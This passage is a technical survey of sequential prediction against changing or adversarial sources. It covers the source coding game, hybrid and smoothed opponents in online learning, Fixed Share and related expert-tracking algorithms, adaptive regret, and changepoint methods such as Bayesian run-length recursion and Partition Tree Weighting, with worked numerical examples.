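Always predicting one half achieves this value, since its log loss is exactly 1 bit on every toss. An opponent can force at least this loss on any other predictor by choosing the 0.9 coin when the predictor gives a 1 a probability of at most one half, and the 0.1 coin otherwise. The divergence between the chosen coin and the forecast is then at least 0.531 bits, with equality only if the forecast is one half. V is the same if the opponent has to write down the whole list of coins in advance, because choosing each coin by a fair toss produces symbols that look like fair coin tosses to anyone without the list.

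The value is also the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, which here flips each transmitted bit with probability 0.1. The opponent's choice of coin corresponds to the transmitted bit, and the toss to the received bit. Each toss gives the forecaster up to 0.531 bits of information about the choice just made, and a forecaster who did not know that choice beforehand loses the same amount. The loss is smaller when the coins are more alike. With biases of 0.4 and 0.6, V is only 0.029.

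If the opponent can change coins at most once per hundred tosses on average, the loss falls to at most h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per toss, which is enough to encode when the changes occur.

Information theorists had studied an opponent of this kind since 1971, when Berger introduced the "source coding game", which Palaiyanur, Chang and Sahai describe and extend in *The source coding game with a cheating switcher*. A player called the switcher chooses one of several known random sources at each step, without seeing what the sources are about to produce. A coder has to prepare a list of strings, called a codebook, that includes a string matching the switcher's output with an average error of at most D. The game is therefore about lossy compression, and it is used to find the total number of bits needed per symbol, including those due to unavoidable randomness.

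Berger found that the coder must handle the worst distribution in the convex hull of the sources, the set of all weighted averages of their distributions. For coins of bias 0.1 and 0.9, this set includes a fair coin, so near-perfect reproduction takes about 1 bit per symbol. If the coder may get one symbol in ten wrong, 0.531 bits per symbol are enough. This rate equals V for the same coins because both are the amount of information that passes through a channel with 10% errors.

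Palaiyanur and colleagues consider a cheating switcher, which sees everything that all the sources will produce before it chooses. In their example, the sources are two coins that show 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 1/4. Both coins show 0 with probability 1/2, both show 1 with probability 1/12, and they differ with probability 5/12. A switcher that picks the 1 whenever they differ outputs 1 with probability 1/12 + 5/12 = 1/2, although neither coin is fair. In general, the only restriction on a cheating switcher is that whenever all the sources' symbols belong to some set, the output must belong to it too. The worst distribution that satisfies this restriction determines the coder's rate.

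The table compares V, for an opponent who does not cheat, with the number of bits per symbol needed for near-perfect reproduction in each version of the game.

| Biases of the two coins | V | Bits: same unknown coin throughout | Bits: switcher | Bits: cheating switcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.971 | 1 | 1 |
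| 1/4 and 1/3 | 0.006 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 1 |

Cheating increases the rate only in the last row, because in the other rows the switcher can already imitate a fair coin. V and the rate can differ greatly. With coins of bias 1/4 and 1/3, the rate is 0.918 bits per symbol, but a forecaster who knew the switcher's choices would still need nearly that many.

### Opponents who cannot aim

Studies of online learning also limit what the opponent can do, but their goal is usually vanishing regret instead of vanishing loss. In a common version, the forecaster sees an input, predicts its label (0 or 1), and then sees the true label. Each expert is a function from inputs to labels, and the regret is the number of mistakes the forecaster makes beyond those of the best expert.

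If nothing limits how the data are chosen, regret can grow in every round even against a simple set of experts. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the expert with threshold θ gives label 1 to every input that is at least θ. An opponent who controls both inputs and labels can use binary search, in each round declaring the label the forecaster did not predict. The first input is 1/2. If its label is 1, the thresholds up to 1/2 remain consistent and the next input is 1/4. If its label is 0, the thresholds above 1/2 remain and the next input is 3/4. The forecaster makes a mistake in every round, but some threshold always agrees with all the labels so far, so the regret grows by 1 per round.

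*Hybrid Stochastic-Adversarial On-line Learning* (Lazaric and Munos, 2009) studies a setting where inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution that the forecaster does not know, while labels can be arbitrary. Its example is a company that predicts which customers will buy a product. The mix of ages and salaries among customers is fairly stable, but their preferences may shift unpredictably when a competitor launches a new product.

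Against this opponent, the regret after n rounds is at most of order

√(n d log n)

where d is the VC dimension of the set of experts, the largest number of inputs that the experts can label in every possible way. For thresholds d = 1, because no threshold can give label 1 to the smaller of two inputs and label 0 to the larger. The average regret therefore vanishes, even though the labels are as arbitrary as before.

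The proof relies on counting groups of thresholds that label the inputs identically. Any n inputs divide the thresholds into at most n + 1 such groups, so the forecaster needs only one expert from each. For a class of VC dimension d, there are at most (en/d)^d groups. If the forecaster knew the inputs in advance, exponential weighting, which favours experts with fewer past mistakes, would keep the regret to about √(2n ln N) for N experts, plus a smaller term for bad luck. With thresholds, this is a regret of about 118 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 5,300 in a million. But when binary search chooses the inputs, the labels can form any of 2^n strings, and each string agrees with some threshold.

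The forecaster does not know the inputs in advance, but it can use past inputs in place of future ones because they come from the same distribution. Lazaric and Munos divide time into periods that double in length, and at the start of each they choose new representative experts using all the inputs so far. Each expert agrees with its representative on every past input, so with high probability the two also agree on nearly all future ones. The resulting regret is of the same order as when the labels are random too, because the VC dimension already allows for every possible labelling.

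Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, describe opponents that are partly predictable and partly arbitrary by restricting the distributions from which they may draw their next move. With no restriction, the opponent can make any move, and with only one permitted distribution, the data are i.i.d. A constrained opponent must follow a fixed rule, such as keeping the total distance between successive moves within a fixed limit. They showed that the difficulty of the labelling problem depends on how the opponent chooses the inputs, not the labels.

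They also studied a smoothed opponent, who chooses each input freely but cannot control a small random error added to it. For thresholds with uniform noise of width γ, the regret after T rounds is at most

2 + √(2T (4 ln T + ln(1/γ)))

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins so narrow that, with high probability, no two noisy inputs fall into the same one. It then needs only one threshold per bin, at the bin's edge, and the bound depends on the number of bins only through its logarithm. Over a million rounds, the bound on the average regret is 0.012 for noise of width 10^(−9) and 0.024 for noise of width 10^(−100). The opponent's binary search fails because the interval of consistent thresholds halves in every round. After about 30 rounds, the interval is narrower than noise of width 10^(−9), and the opponent can no longer aim inputs at its middle.

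Rakhlin and colleagues prove a bound under which average regret vanishes if ln(1/γ), where γ is the width of the noise, grows more slowly than T. Their conclusion that noise exponentially small in T is enough is too strong if taken literally, because with noise of width 2^(−T), binary search works almost undisturbed for nearly all T rounds.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty later allowed the opponent to choose a new input distribution in every round, provided that no set of inputs has more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. The regret is then of order √(T d log(1/σ)), up to logarithmic factors in T. Each input can be treated as a selection from about (log T)/σ uniform draws, so the opponent's sequence lies within a somewhat larger i.i.d. sample. This connects the smoothed opponent to the hybrid one, but in the hybrid setting the fixed distribution can be arbitrarily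 concentrated.

With log loss, a forecaster can do better than √n. Bhatt and Kim (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss with side information*, consider i.i.d. inputs and an unknown function, from a set of VC dimension d, that assigns each input to one of two coins of unknown bias. The label is a toss of that coin. If the forecaster knows all the inputs in advance, a mixture over the groups of functions has a loss of at most

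d log2(en/d) + log2(n/2 + 1) + 0.3 bits

which is about 21 bits for d = 1 and n = 1,000. The first term is the cost of finding the right group, and the rest is the cost of learning two biases.

When the inputs arrive one at a time from an unknown distribution, earlier non-constructive proofs show that a loss of order d log n is possible. Bhatt and Kim construct a predictor with a bound of order √(dn) log n, and they asked for an explicit predictor that achieves d log n. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, with arbitrary labels. The forecaster must fix one strategy for all input distributions, and regret is computed for the worst sequence of labels for the inputs that occur.

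Computation is another obstacle, because the forecaster may need a huge number of representatives. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound on the number of groups is about 2 × 10^24. *Oracle-Efficient Hybrid Online Learning with Unknown Distribution* (2024) began a search for algorithms that avoid listing the representatives and instead call an "oracle", a routine that finds the expert that best fits a given set of data. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) continues this work.

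*Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) limits the labels as well as the inputs. The opponent must label each input with some function from a fixed set, but may use a different function in every round. It is an open question whether a joint measure of the complexity of the experts and the opponent's functions determines how much data a forecaster needs.

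## Tracking the best expert when the best one changes

The bounds on loss for changing and partly arbitrary sources all assume something about the source, such as a limit on how often it changes or a rule that certain symbols follow. Regret bounds for mixtures of experts hold without such assumptions, even if no expert describes the source. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) adopts the slogan "we do not understand the data".

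An equal mixture of N experts has a regret of at most log2 N bits against the best single expert on every string. This guarantee can be of little use on changing data, because every expert may predict badly on the string as a whole.

For example, suppose one expert always gives a 1 probability 0.1 and the other always gives it 0.9. The source tosses a coin of bias 0.1 for 250 steps, then one of bias 0.9 for 250 steps, and then repeats both segments, for a total of 1,000 steps and three switches. A forecaster who always followed the right expert would have an expected log loss of 469 bits. Each expert alone has the wrong bias for half the steps, losing about 3 bits on each of them, and has an expected total loss of 1,737 bits. Always predicting one half loses only 1,000 bits. The mixture of the two experts does about as badly as the better one, because its loss is within 1 bit of that expert's.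 By the end of the first segment, the weight of the 0.9 expert has fallen to about 2^(−634) of the other's, and it needs the whole second segment to regain equal weight.

A more demanding comparison is with a sequence of experts. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) splits the data into segments, selects an expert for each, and adds up the losses of the selected experts on their segments. The tracking regret is the regret against the best such sequence with at most k switches, chosen in hindsight. The limit on switches is essential because, if one expert is certain that every symbol is 0 and another that every symbol is 1, some sequence of the two predicts any binary string perfectly.

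### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, gave an algorithm called Fixed Share that competes with such sequences and keeps only one weight per expert. They had introduced it under that name in 1995. Its one parameter, the switching rate α, is a guess at how often the best expert changes.

1. Give each of the N experts the weight 1/N.
2. Forecast the next symbol with the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.
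3. Loss update: when the symbol arrives, multiply each expert's weight by the probability that the expert gave to that symbol, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. Call the results v(1), …, v(N).
4. Share update: let each expert keep a fraction 1 − α of its weight and give the rest to the other experts in equal parts. The new weight of expert i is

w(i) = (1 − α) v(i) + (α/(N − 1)) × (1 − v(i))

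5. Return to step 2.

Without step 4, the algorithm would be the ordinary mixture. The share update keeps every weight at or above α/(N − 1), provided α is at most (N − 1)/N, which limits how far any expert can fall behind. With the two coins and α = 0.003, the lower-weight expert trails by at most 8.4 bits when its segment begins. It then gains about 2.5 bits per toss on average and takes the lead after about four tosses, compared with 250 for the ordinary mixture.

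For every string of length T and every sequence of experts with k switches, the regret of Fixed Share is at most

log2 N + k log2(N − 1) + k log2(1/α) + (T − k − 1) log2(1/(1 − α))

The terms are the bits needed to identify the starting expert, identify the new expert at each switch, encode that a switch occurs at those points, and encode that none occurs elsewhere. The best rate is α = k/(T − 1), which makes the last two terms sum to (T − 1) h(k/(T − 1)).

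With 2 experts, 1,000 steps and 3 switches, the best rate is about 0.003 and the bound is 1 + 0 + 25.1 + 4.3 ≈ 30.5 bits. In the coin example, this makes the expected log loss at most about 500 bits, half the loss from always predicting one half. Still with 3 switches, the bound is 42.3 bits for 10 experts and 1,000 steps, and 60.4 bits for 2 experts and a million steps.

A sequence of experts with many switches can fit the data better but give a weaker guarantee. In hindsight, one could follow the 0.9 expert at every 1 and the 0.1 expert at every 0, which would reduce the log loss from 469 to 152 bits. But that sequence switches about 180 times, and the regret bound for so many switches is about 680 bits. It therefore guarantees a total loss of at most about 830 bits, much weaker than the 500 bits from the sequence with three switches.

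### A mixture over sequences of experts

Herbster and Warmuth presented Fixed Share as an alternative to the standard way of mixing experts. Vovk (1999) showed in *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* that it is a special case of the standard method, in which the components of the mixture are sequences of experts.

To obtain the weights, imagine someone who starts with an expert chosen at random and, after each step, switches with probability α to a different expert, again chosen at random. This person follows a particular sequence with k switches over T steps with probability

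(1/N) × (α/(N − 1))^k × (1 − α)^(T−k−1)

If the mixture gives each sequence this probability as its weight, then −log2 of the weight is exactly the regret bound of Fixed Share.

With two experts and 1,000 steps, the forecaster can account for all 2^1000 sequences of experts without listing them, by adding up the weights of the sequences that currently follow the same expert. The total for expert i is its weight in Fixed Share. The loss update applies Bayes' rule, and the share update moves the fraction α of each expert's weight that belongs to sequences switching at this step. Willems's linear method adds up weights in the same way, and its experts are in effect Krichevsky-Trofimov estimators that start at different times.

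Koolen and de Rooij describe the construction as a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the expert in use. The share update follows from the state's transition probabilities, and changing them produces other known algorithms. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary mixture. If a switch may also pick the current expert again, setting α = 1 gives a forecaster that averages the experts with the same weights at every step.

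Vovk treats overconfident experts in a similar way. An expert who gives probability 0 to a symbol that then occurs has infinite loss, and an ordinary mixture removes that expert for good. Vovk's forecaster instead assumes that, at each step, a cautious forecast replaces the expert's own with probability α. For binary data the cautious forecast is one half. If an expert makes k of these errors in T steps, and each is counted as a loss of 1 bit, the forecaster's log loss exceeds the expert's by at most log2 N + k log2(1/α) + (T − k) log2(1/(1 − α)) bits.

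These weights need not express a belief about the world. Koolen and de Rooij point out that the experts usually don't generate the data, so there is no true sequence of experts to have beliefs about. A mixture over many sequences can also predict much better than any one of them.

### Switching at a steady rate

If the number of switches grows in proportion to T, so that k/T tends to a fixed f, the bound for well-tuned Fixed Share tends to

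h(f) + f log2(N − 1) bits per step

| Switches per step f | 2 experts | 10 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.112 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.786 | 1.465 |

No forecaster can guarantee a smaller regret for all sets of experts. Take two experts, one certain of 0 and the other certain of 1. On a string that flips between 0s and 1s at rate f, the sequence of experts that is always right switches at rate f and has zero log loss, so the regret against it is the forecaster's whole log loss. By the lower bound for changing coins, for f up to 1/2 every predictor loses at least h(f) bits per symbol on some such string. Fixed Share attains this value. After a 0, all the weight is on the expert certain of 0, and the share update moves α of it to the other expert, so the forecast probability of a flip is always α. The same argument for N experts,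 each certain of a different symbol, gives h(f) + f log2(N − 1) for f up to (N − 1)/N.

Arbitrary switching therefore still adds loss when the forecaster is compared with experts instead of the true source. The comparison sequence switches at the right times because it is chosen in hindsight, while the forecaster has to discover each switch from the data. For a finite set of experts, average regret is guaranteed to vanish only if switches become rare.

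In the earlier bound for coins with any bias, each change added (1/2) log2(1/α) + 1 bits for learning the new bias, instead of the log2(N − 1) bits for picking a new expert. At one change per hundred symbols, this is 4.3 bits, about the same as for picking one of 20 experts, even though the bias can take infinitely many values.

### When the forecaster does not know the rate

A poor guess at α can raise the loss bound substantially, and guessing too high raises it more than guessing too low. In the example with 30.5 bits, a rate ten times too low raises the bound to 36.5 bits, and a rate ten times too high raises it to 59.9. The excess from a wrong guess grows in proportion to T, so the forecaster needs some way to learn the rate.

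Volf and Willems mixed over all values of α, with the same prior that the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule uses for a coin. Koolen and de Rooij report that the resulting log loss exceeds that of Fixed Share with the best α by at most 1 + (1/2) log2 T bits. Bousquet explains in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* that this excess is the loss from estimating the bias of one coin. But the forecaster must track the number of past switches, as in Willems's quadratic method, so the computation grows with T². Monteleoni and Jaakkola reduced the computation by using a grid of about √T values of α, which requires knowing T in advance and adds only a constant to the bound.

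Vovk's prior for α puts much more weight on rates near 0, so it costs almost nothing if no switch ever occurs. A simpler option is to let the rate fall with time. If the probability of a switch just before step t is 1/t, the terms for not switching telescope to at most log2 T bits in total, and each switch adds at most log2 T bits. The regret is then at most

log2 N + k log2(N − 1) + (k + 1) log2 T

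and the forecaster still keeps one weight per expert. The table compares the bounds for 2 experts and 1,000 steps.

| Treatment of the switching rate | 3 switches, bits | No switches, bits | Numbers stored per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rate known in advance | 30.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Mixture with the Krichevsky-Trofimov prior | 36.4 | 7.0 | up to T |
| Mixture with Vovk's prior | 36.6 | 1.1 | up to T |
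| Rate 1/t | 40.9 | 11.0 | 1 |

A falling rate suits data with few switches. If switches continue at a steady rate, each one adds as many as log2 T bits, and the bound on the regret per step keeps growing. *Universality of Bayesian Predictions* (Sancetta, 2012) uses a falling rate with a continuous family of models instead of a list of experts. The true parameter may take a new value in each of S segments. If the prior puts enough weight near every parameter value, the average loss vanishes whenever S ln T grows more slowly than T.

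*Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) uses a trained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to control the sharing.

### Losses other than log loss

Fixed Share also works when experts make plain guesses. The loss update then multiplies an expert's weight by β^loss, for some β between 0 and 1. For some loss functions, called mixable, the forecaster can always combine the experts' guesses in a way that preserves the regret bound for log loss, up to a constant factor. Squared error on guesses between 0 and 1 is mixable, and the example's 30.5 bits become a regret of 10.6 in total squared error.

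Without mixability, regret is larger. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026) gives Fixed Share's regret as order k log(NT) for mixable losses and √(Tk log(NT)) for losses that are only bounded. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) derive a lower bound of order √(kT) for convex losses by dividing time into k + 1 blocks and drawing random losses in each, so no algorithm can avoid the square root in general. When the best expert switches at a steady rate, k grows in proportion to T, and average regret does not vanish here either.

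When the loss per step is at most 1, Herbster and Warmuth replace the length of the data in the regret bound with the total loss of the best sequence of experts. Their Variable Share algorithm makes an expert with loss l give up a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^l of its weight, so an expert that makes no errors gives up nothing. If the best sequence has no loss, the regret stays bounded however long the data are.

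### Experts that return

The term k log2(N − 1) allows for a switch to any other expert each time. Yoav Freund asked what happens if the best sequence keeps returning to a small pool of m experts. In principle, the forecaster should need to identify the pool only once and then choose within it at each switch. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) solved the problem in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* and tested the solution on artificial data.

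In their main test, 20,000 experts predict a random binary outcome at each of 1,400 steps, and the loss is squared error. The best expert changes every 200 steps, in the order expert 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. The current best expert predicts within 0.15 of the outcome and has an expected loss of 0.0075 per step, while every other expert predicts within 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.083.

Describing this sequence takes about 101 bits if we name the pool of three experts first, and about 156 bits if we name one of the 20,000 experts at every switch, as Fixed Share in effect does. Freund suggested running Fixed Share on every possible pool and mixing the results. This would come close to 101 bits, but it would mean running Fixed Share on about 1.3 trillion pools of three.

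Bousquet and Warmuth change only the share update. Their forecaster stores the weights from after each earlier loss update, called past posteriors. At every step it mixes a total fraction α of these into the current weights, divided among them in inverse proportion to their age. An expert that led in an earlier segment has a large weight in many past posteriors, so it regains much more weight than an expert that has never done well. Storing every past posterior takes Nt numbers by step t, but an approximation needs only about N log t.

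In the test, the ordinary mixture learned to follow expert 1 and stayed with it. Fixed Share recovered after every switch, but each switch caused a burst of extra loss of about the same size. The new method had smaller bursts whenever an earlier expert returned, at steps 401, 601, 1,001 and 1,201. When ten experts took turns over three cycles, the new method did slightly worse than Fixed Share in the first cycle, when every expert was new, and better in the later ones.

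Fixed Share did worst in a test that alternated segments of 200 steps for one expert with segments of 50 for another, losing even more than the ordinary mixture, which treats the short segments as noise. The likely reason is that the expert for the short segments starts each one at least 14.3 bits behind, because Fixed Share divides the shared weight among 20,000 experts. It gains only about 0.22 bits per step, so it would need at least 65 steps to catch up. With past posteriors, this expert's weight rose a little higher in each short segment, and after five of them it could recover before the segment ended.

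Both methods do somewhat better in these tests than they normally would, because Bousquet and Warmuth set the switching rate to its best value, which a forecaster would not normally know. The proved bound is also weaker than the measured results. It is at most about twice the number of bits in the description, plus a small extra term, because it counts the location of each switch twice. In the main test it comes to about 170 bits, more than the 156 for Fixed Share. At the same switching rate, the bound would show an advantage over Fixed Share only after roughly a dozen switches.

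*Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) later narrowed this gap, obtaining better bounds by letting the influence of past posteriors decay geometrically. Its method needs computation per step only proportional to the number of experts.

In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), the experts differ only in how much past data they use, with expert j recommending an investment portfolio from the last j days. The benchmark is the best sequence of window lengths with a limited number of switches. A forecaster who competes with such a sequence does not have to decide in advance how quickly old data become useless.

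### Regret on every interval

Tracking regret adds up the losses over the whole sequence, so good forecasts elsewhere could offset a long stretch of bad ones. A stricter goal is small regret on every time interval, measured against the best expert on that interval. According to Assos and colleagues, Hazan and Seshadhri introduced this goal in 2009 under the name adaptive regret.

Fixed Share with the rate 1/t meets it for log loss. Consider an interval that begins at step r and ends at step s. When it begins, the share update has just given every expert a weight of at least 1/(r(N − 1)), or 1/N if r = 1. The probability of following one expert from r to s without a switch is r/s. The product of the two is at least 1/(Ns), so the regret on the interval is at most

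log2 N + log2 s bits

With two experts, the regret is at most 21 bits on any interval within the first million steps. That is at most 0.0021 bits per step on an interval of 10,000 steps, but the guarantee is useless on an interval of ten. For losses that are only bounded, regret grows much faster with time, and a bound that depends on the total time elapsed can be useless even on quite long intervals. Daniely and colleagues strengthened the guarantee in 2015 so that it depends on the length of the interval.

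A regret bound that holds on every interval also bounds tracking regret, since it can be summed over the k + 1 segments of any sequence of experts. Hazan and Seshadhri's method starts a new copy of an existing algorithm at every step and combines the forecasts of all the copies. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) reports that this method is equivalent to Fixed Share when the experts form a finite list. So is a method that adds virtual experts who "sleep" until some starting time and then copy a real expert. In both cases, all copies that currently follow the same expert merge into a single weight.

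### Too many experts to list

Fixed Share cannot keep one weight per expert if the experts are all possible coins. The forecaster can instead take an algorithm that already competes with the whole set, such as the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, start a new copy of it at every step, and treat the copies as the experts. This would create T copies after T steps, so Hazan and Seshadhri discard most of them and keep a number of order log T. If the original algorithm has regret at most R(T) against any fixed expert, and the loss is curved enough to be mixable, the pruned method's regret on every interval is of order R(T) log T + (log T)².

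Fixed Share takes the experts' forecasts as given, so an expert that learns from the entire past still uses old data in a new segment. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* deals with experts that should learn only from their own segment. Restricting them this way generally multiplies the work by T, because each expert needs a copy for every possible segment start, but the extra work is unnecessary when the experts are hidden Markov models.

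Several recent papers extend tracking to other large sets. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) develops a version of Fixed Share for an infinite set and uses it to detect changes in data. In *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (2026), the experts are complete strategies for a game with several moves, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the game. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) converts a guarantee against sequences that switch into one against a target that may move at every step.

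When the set of experts is large, it can be computationally hard to take advantage of experts that become best again. Assos and colleagues consider experts that form a continuous region in d dimensions, such as all weighted averages of a group of forecasters, with losses that are mixable, as squared error is. Covering the region with a fine grid and running Bousquet and Warmuth's algorithm on the grid points gives regret of order md + k, ignoring logarithms, against a sequence with k switches among m points. But the number of grid points, and so the running time, grows exponentially with d. Fast algorithms learn again after every switch, and their regret is of order dk.

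Assos and colleagues prove that, if a standard conjecture about hidden cliques is true, no fast algorithm can close this gap, even when the sequence alternates between only two points. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm can tell a purely random hypergraph, a network whose links each join several nodes, from one that also contains a small, fully linked hidden group of nodes. The proof converts the hypergraph into a series of losses. If there is a hidden group, a sequence that switches between two points does very well, so a forecaster with small tracking regret must do well too. Otherwise, the losses are random and no forecaster can do well. A fast forecaster with small tracking regret would therefore detect the hidden group, contradicting the conjecture.

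Under the conjecture, the regret of every fast algorithm is at least about k√d on some data. With 100 dimensions, 1,000 switches and two points, and again ignoring logarithms and constants, the grid method's regret is about 1,200, the fast algorithms' is about 100,000, and the conjectured minimum for any fast algorithm is about 10,000. It is not known where between 10,000 and 100,000 the best achievable regret for a fast algorithm lies. If the losses curve strongly in every direction, as the squared distance to a target does, learning a new point adds so little regret that fast algorithms have a regret of order k, up to logarithms, whatever the dimension and whether or not old points return.

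## Change-point models that run fast, and networks trained on changing data

Willems's linear method, which mixes over every pattern of changes, runs one forecaster for each time the current segment might have begun, so at the millionth symbol it has a million forecasters to update. Later models also mix over patterns but weight them differently, which makes the models faster or better suited to other data. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on changing data and compared the networks' forecasts with those of the mixtures.

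### Tracking the length of the current run

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a forecaster that keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of symbols since the last change. Fearnhead and Liu independently derived the same recursion for these probabilities that year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

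The method needs a segment model, which forecasts the next symbol from the last r symbols, and a hazard rate. The hazard rate H(d) is the probability that a segment ends after d symbols, given that it has lasted that long:

H(d) = P(length = d) / P(length ≥ d)

When a symbol arrives, the forecaster updates the run lengths as follows.

1. Multiply the probability of each run length r by the probability that its forecast gave to the symbol.
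2. Move a fraction 1 − H(r+1) of the result to run length r + 1, for the case where the segment continues.
3. Add up what remains and assign it to run length 0, for the case where a change comes right after this symbol.
4. Rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The next forecast is the average of the forecasts for all run lengths, weighted by these probabilities.

In the string 00000111, the coin changes after the fifth symbol. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 at every step and the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule makes the forecasts within each segment. After five 0s, run length 5 has probability 0.718, run length 0 has 0.100, and run lengths 1 to 4 share the rest. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.083 under run length 5 and 0.5 under run length 0. The average over all run lengths, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.140.

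When a 1 then arrives, the old segment's probability becomes 0.718 × 0.083 / 0.140 ≈ 0.428, and the probability of a segment starting with this symbol becomes 0.100 × 0.5 / 0.140 ≈ 0.357. Nine tenths of each moves on to the next run length, leaving 0.385 and 0.322. The table continues the calculation.

| Symbols so far | Segment began at symbol 1 | Segment begins at symbol 6 | Forecast of a 1 next | Same forecast without restarts |
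|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 0.718 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.083 |
| 000001 | 0.385 | 0.322 | 0.451 | 0.214 |
| 0000011 | 0.165 | 0.482 | 0.662 | 0.313 |
| 00000111 | 0.070 | 0.546 | 0.764 | 0.389 |

The total log loss on the eight symbols is 6.9 bits, compared with 9.5 bits for the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule without restarts and 3.7 bits for a forecaster who knew when to restart it.

If the hazard rate is 1/(2d), the recursion is Willems's linear method, in which a change becomes less likely as a segment ages. Adams and MacKay used a constant rate in all their experiments, so a segment was equally likely to end at any age.

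A constant hazard rate works well when changes keep occurring at that rate. With one change per 250 symbols and a matching hazard rate, the guaranteed loss is 0.058 bits per symbol, against 0.077 for the linear method. But if the changes stop, the forecaster still gives probability H to run length 0, which forecasts one half. On a sequence of 0s, the next 0 therefore never gets a probability above 1 − H/2. With H = 1/250, this adds at least about 2,900 bits over a million symbols, while the linear method loses at most about 22.

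The segment model is a separate component, so the same recursion handles many kinds of data. Adams and MacKay applied it to 4,050 measurements of rock from a drilled well, with a jumping mean; to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, with a jumping variance; and to the dates of British coal-mining disasters, with a jumping rate. In the well data, the run length dropped towards zero near the abrupt shifts. These are illustrations, since they did not compare the method with other forecasters in the paper, and they set the hazard rate by hand.

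Like the linear method, the exact recursion takes more work with each successive step. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths when their total probability falls below a threshold such as 10^(−4). The average work per step is then roughly proportional to the expected run length, although the worst case is no better. Once the forecaster discards a starting time, the mixture's guarantee no longer covers it, even if later data favour it.

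### Dividing time into halves

Veness, White and colleagues (2012), in *Partition Tree Weighting*, cut the work by mixing over fewer patterns. Imagine a stretch of 2^d symbols and a fair coin that decides whether to divide it at the midpoint. If it does, another toss decides whether to divide each half, and so on down to single symbols. Let ρ be any predictor for a single segment. Partition Tree Weighting (PTW) gives the string x the probability

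PTW_d(x) = 1/2 × ρ(x) + 1/2 × PTW_(d−1)(first half of x) × PTW_(d−1)(second half of x)

and PTW_0 is just ρ on one symbol. The first term covers the case of no division. With the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule as ρ, the string 00000111 as a whole has probability 0.00137. The recursion gives the halves 0000 and 0111 probabilities 0.186 and 0.049. The mixture therefore gives the string

1/2 × 0.00137 + 1/2 × 0.186 × 0.049 ≈ 0.0052

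which is a log loss of 7.6 bits. For 00001111, where the change falls at the midpoint, the log loss is only 5.8 bits.

The number of divisions grows rapidly with d, from 5 for four symbols to 677 for 16 and 458,330 for 32. But each symbol lies in only one interval of each length. With 1,024 symbols, the forecaster runs 11 copies of ρ at any time, for intervals of 1,024, 512, 256 symbols and so on down to 1. It stores only a few numbers for intervals that have ended. For a million symbols it runs 21 copies, while the linear method would need up to a million.

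The drawback is that most changes do not fall on the boundaries of large intervals. To place a boundary after symbol 300 out of 1,024, the forecaster has to cut time into nine intervals, four before the boundary (256, 32, 8 and 4 symbols long) and five after it, and relearn the coin's bias in each. In Willems's example, with 1,000 symbols and changes at 301, 401 and 601, the coarsest suitable division has 18 intervals. Its weight of 2^(−35) contributes 35 bits to the loss bound, and the 18 copies of the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule contribute 60, for a total of 95. The corresponding bounds are 71 bits for the linear method and 55 for the quadratic one.

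Veness and colleagues also prove a bound that holds wherever the changes fall. For S segments in n symbols, write L for log2 n, rounded up, plus 1. The loss is at most

S L × [ 3 + (1/2) log2(n/(S L)) ] bits, with n/(S L) rounded up

For the example this gives about 232 bits. Each change adds on the order of (log n)² bits, compared with log n for the linear method. For a fixed number of changes, the average loss still vanishes. With three changes in a million symbols, the bound is 821 bits, or 0.0008 bits per symbol. If the forecaster does not know n in advance, it can add a level to the tree whenever the data outgrow it, and each new level adds at most 0.6 bits.

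Veness and colleagues tested PTW on random binary sequences with random change times and biases, averaging over 50 runs. PTW had noticeably lower loss than the other fast methods they tried when there were few segments. With many segments, a method by György, Linder and Lugosi did slightly better but took about five times as long.

They also put PTW inside a file compressor that keeps a separate bit forecaster for each recent context, and ran it on the 18 files of the Calgary Corpus, a standard test set. Compared with the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, PTW reduced the compressed size of a file of geophysical data from 4.38 to 4.20 bits per byte, and that of a program file from 2.39 to 2.25. It made almost no difference on English text. A heuristic that needs little computation and gradually discounts old counts came close to PTW on most files and beat it by 0.01 bits per byte on two. Two other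 change-point methods did much worse than the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule on text, probably because most contexts occur too rarely to benefit from a prior that favours frequent changes.

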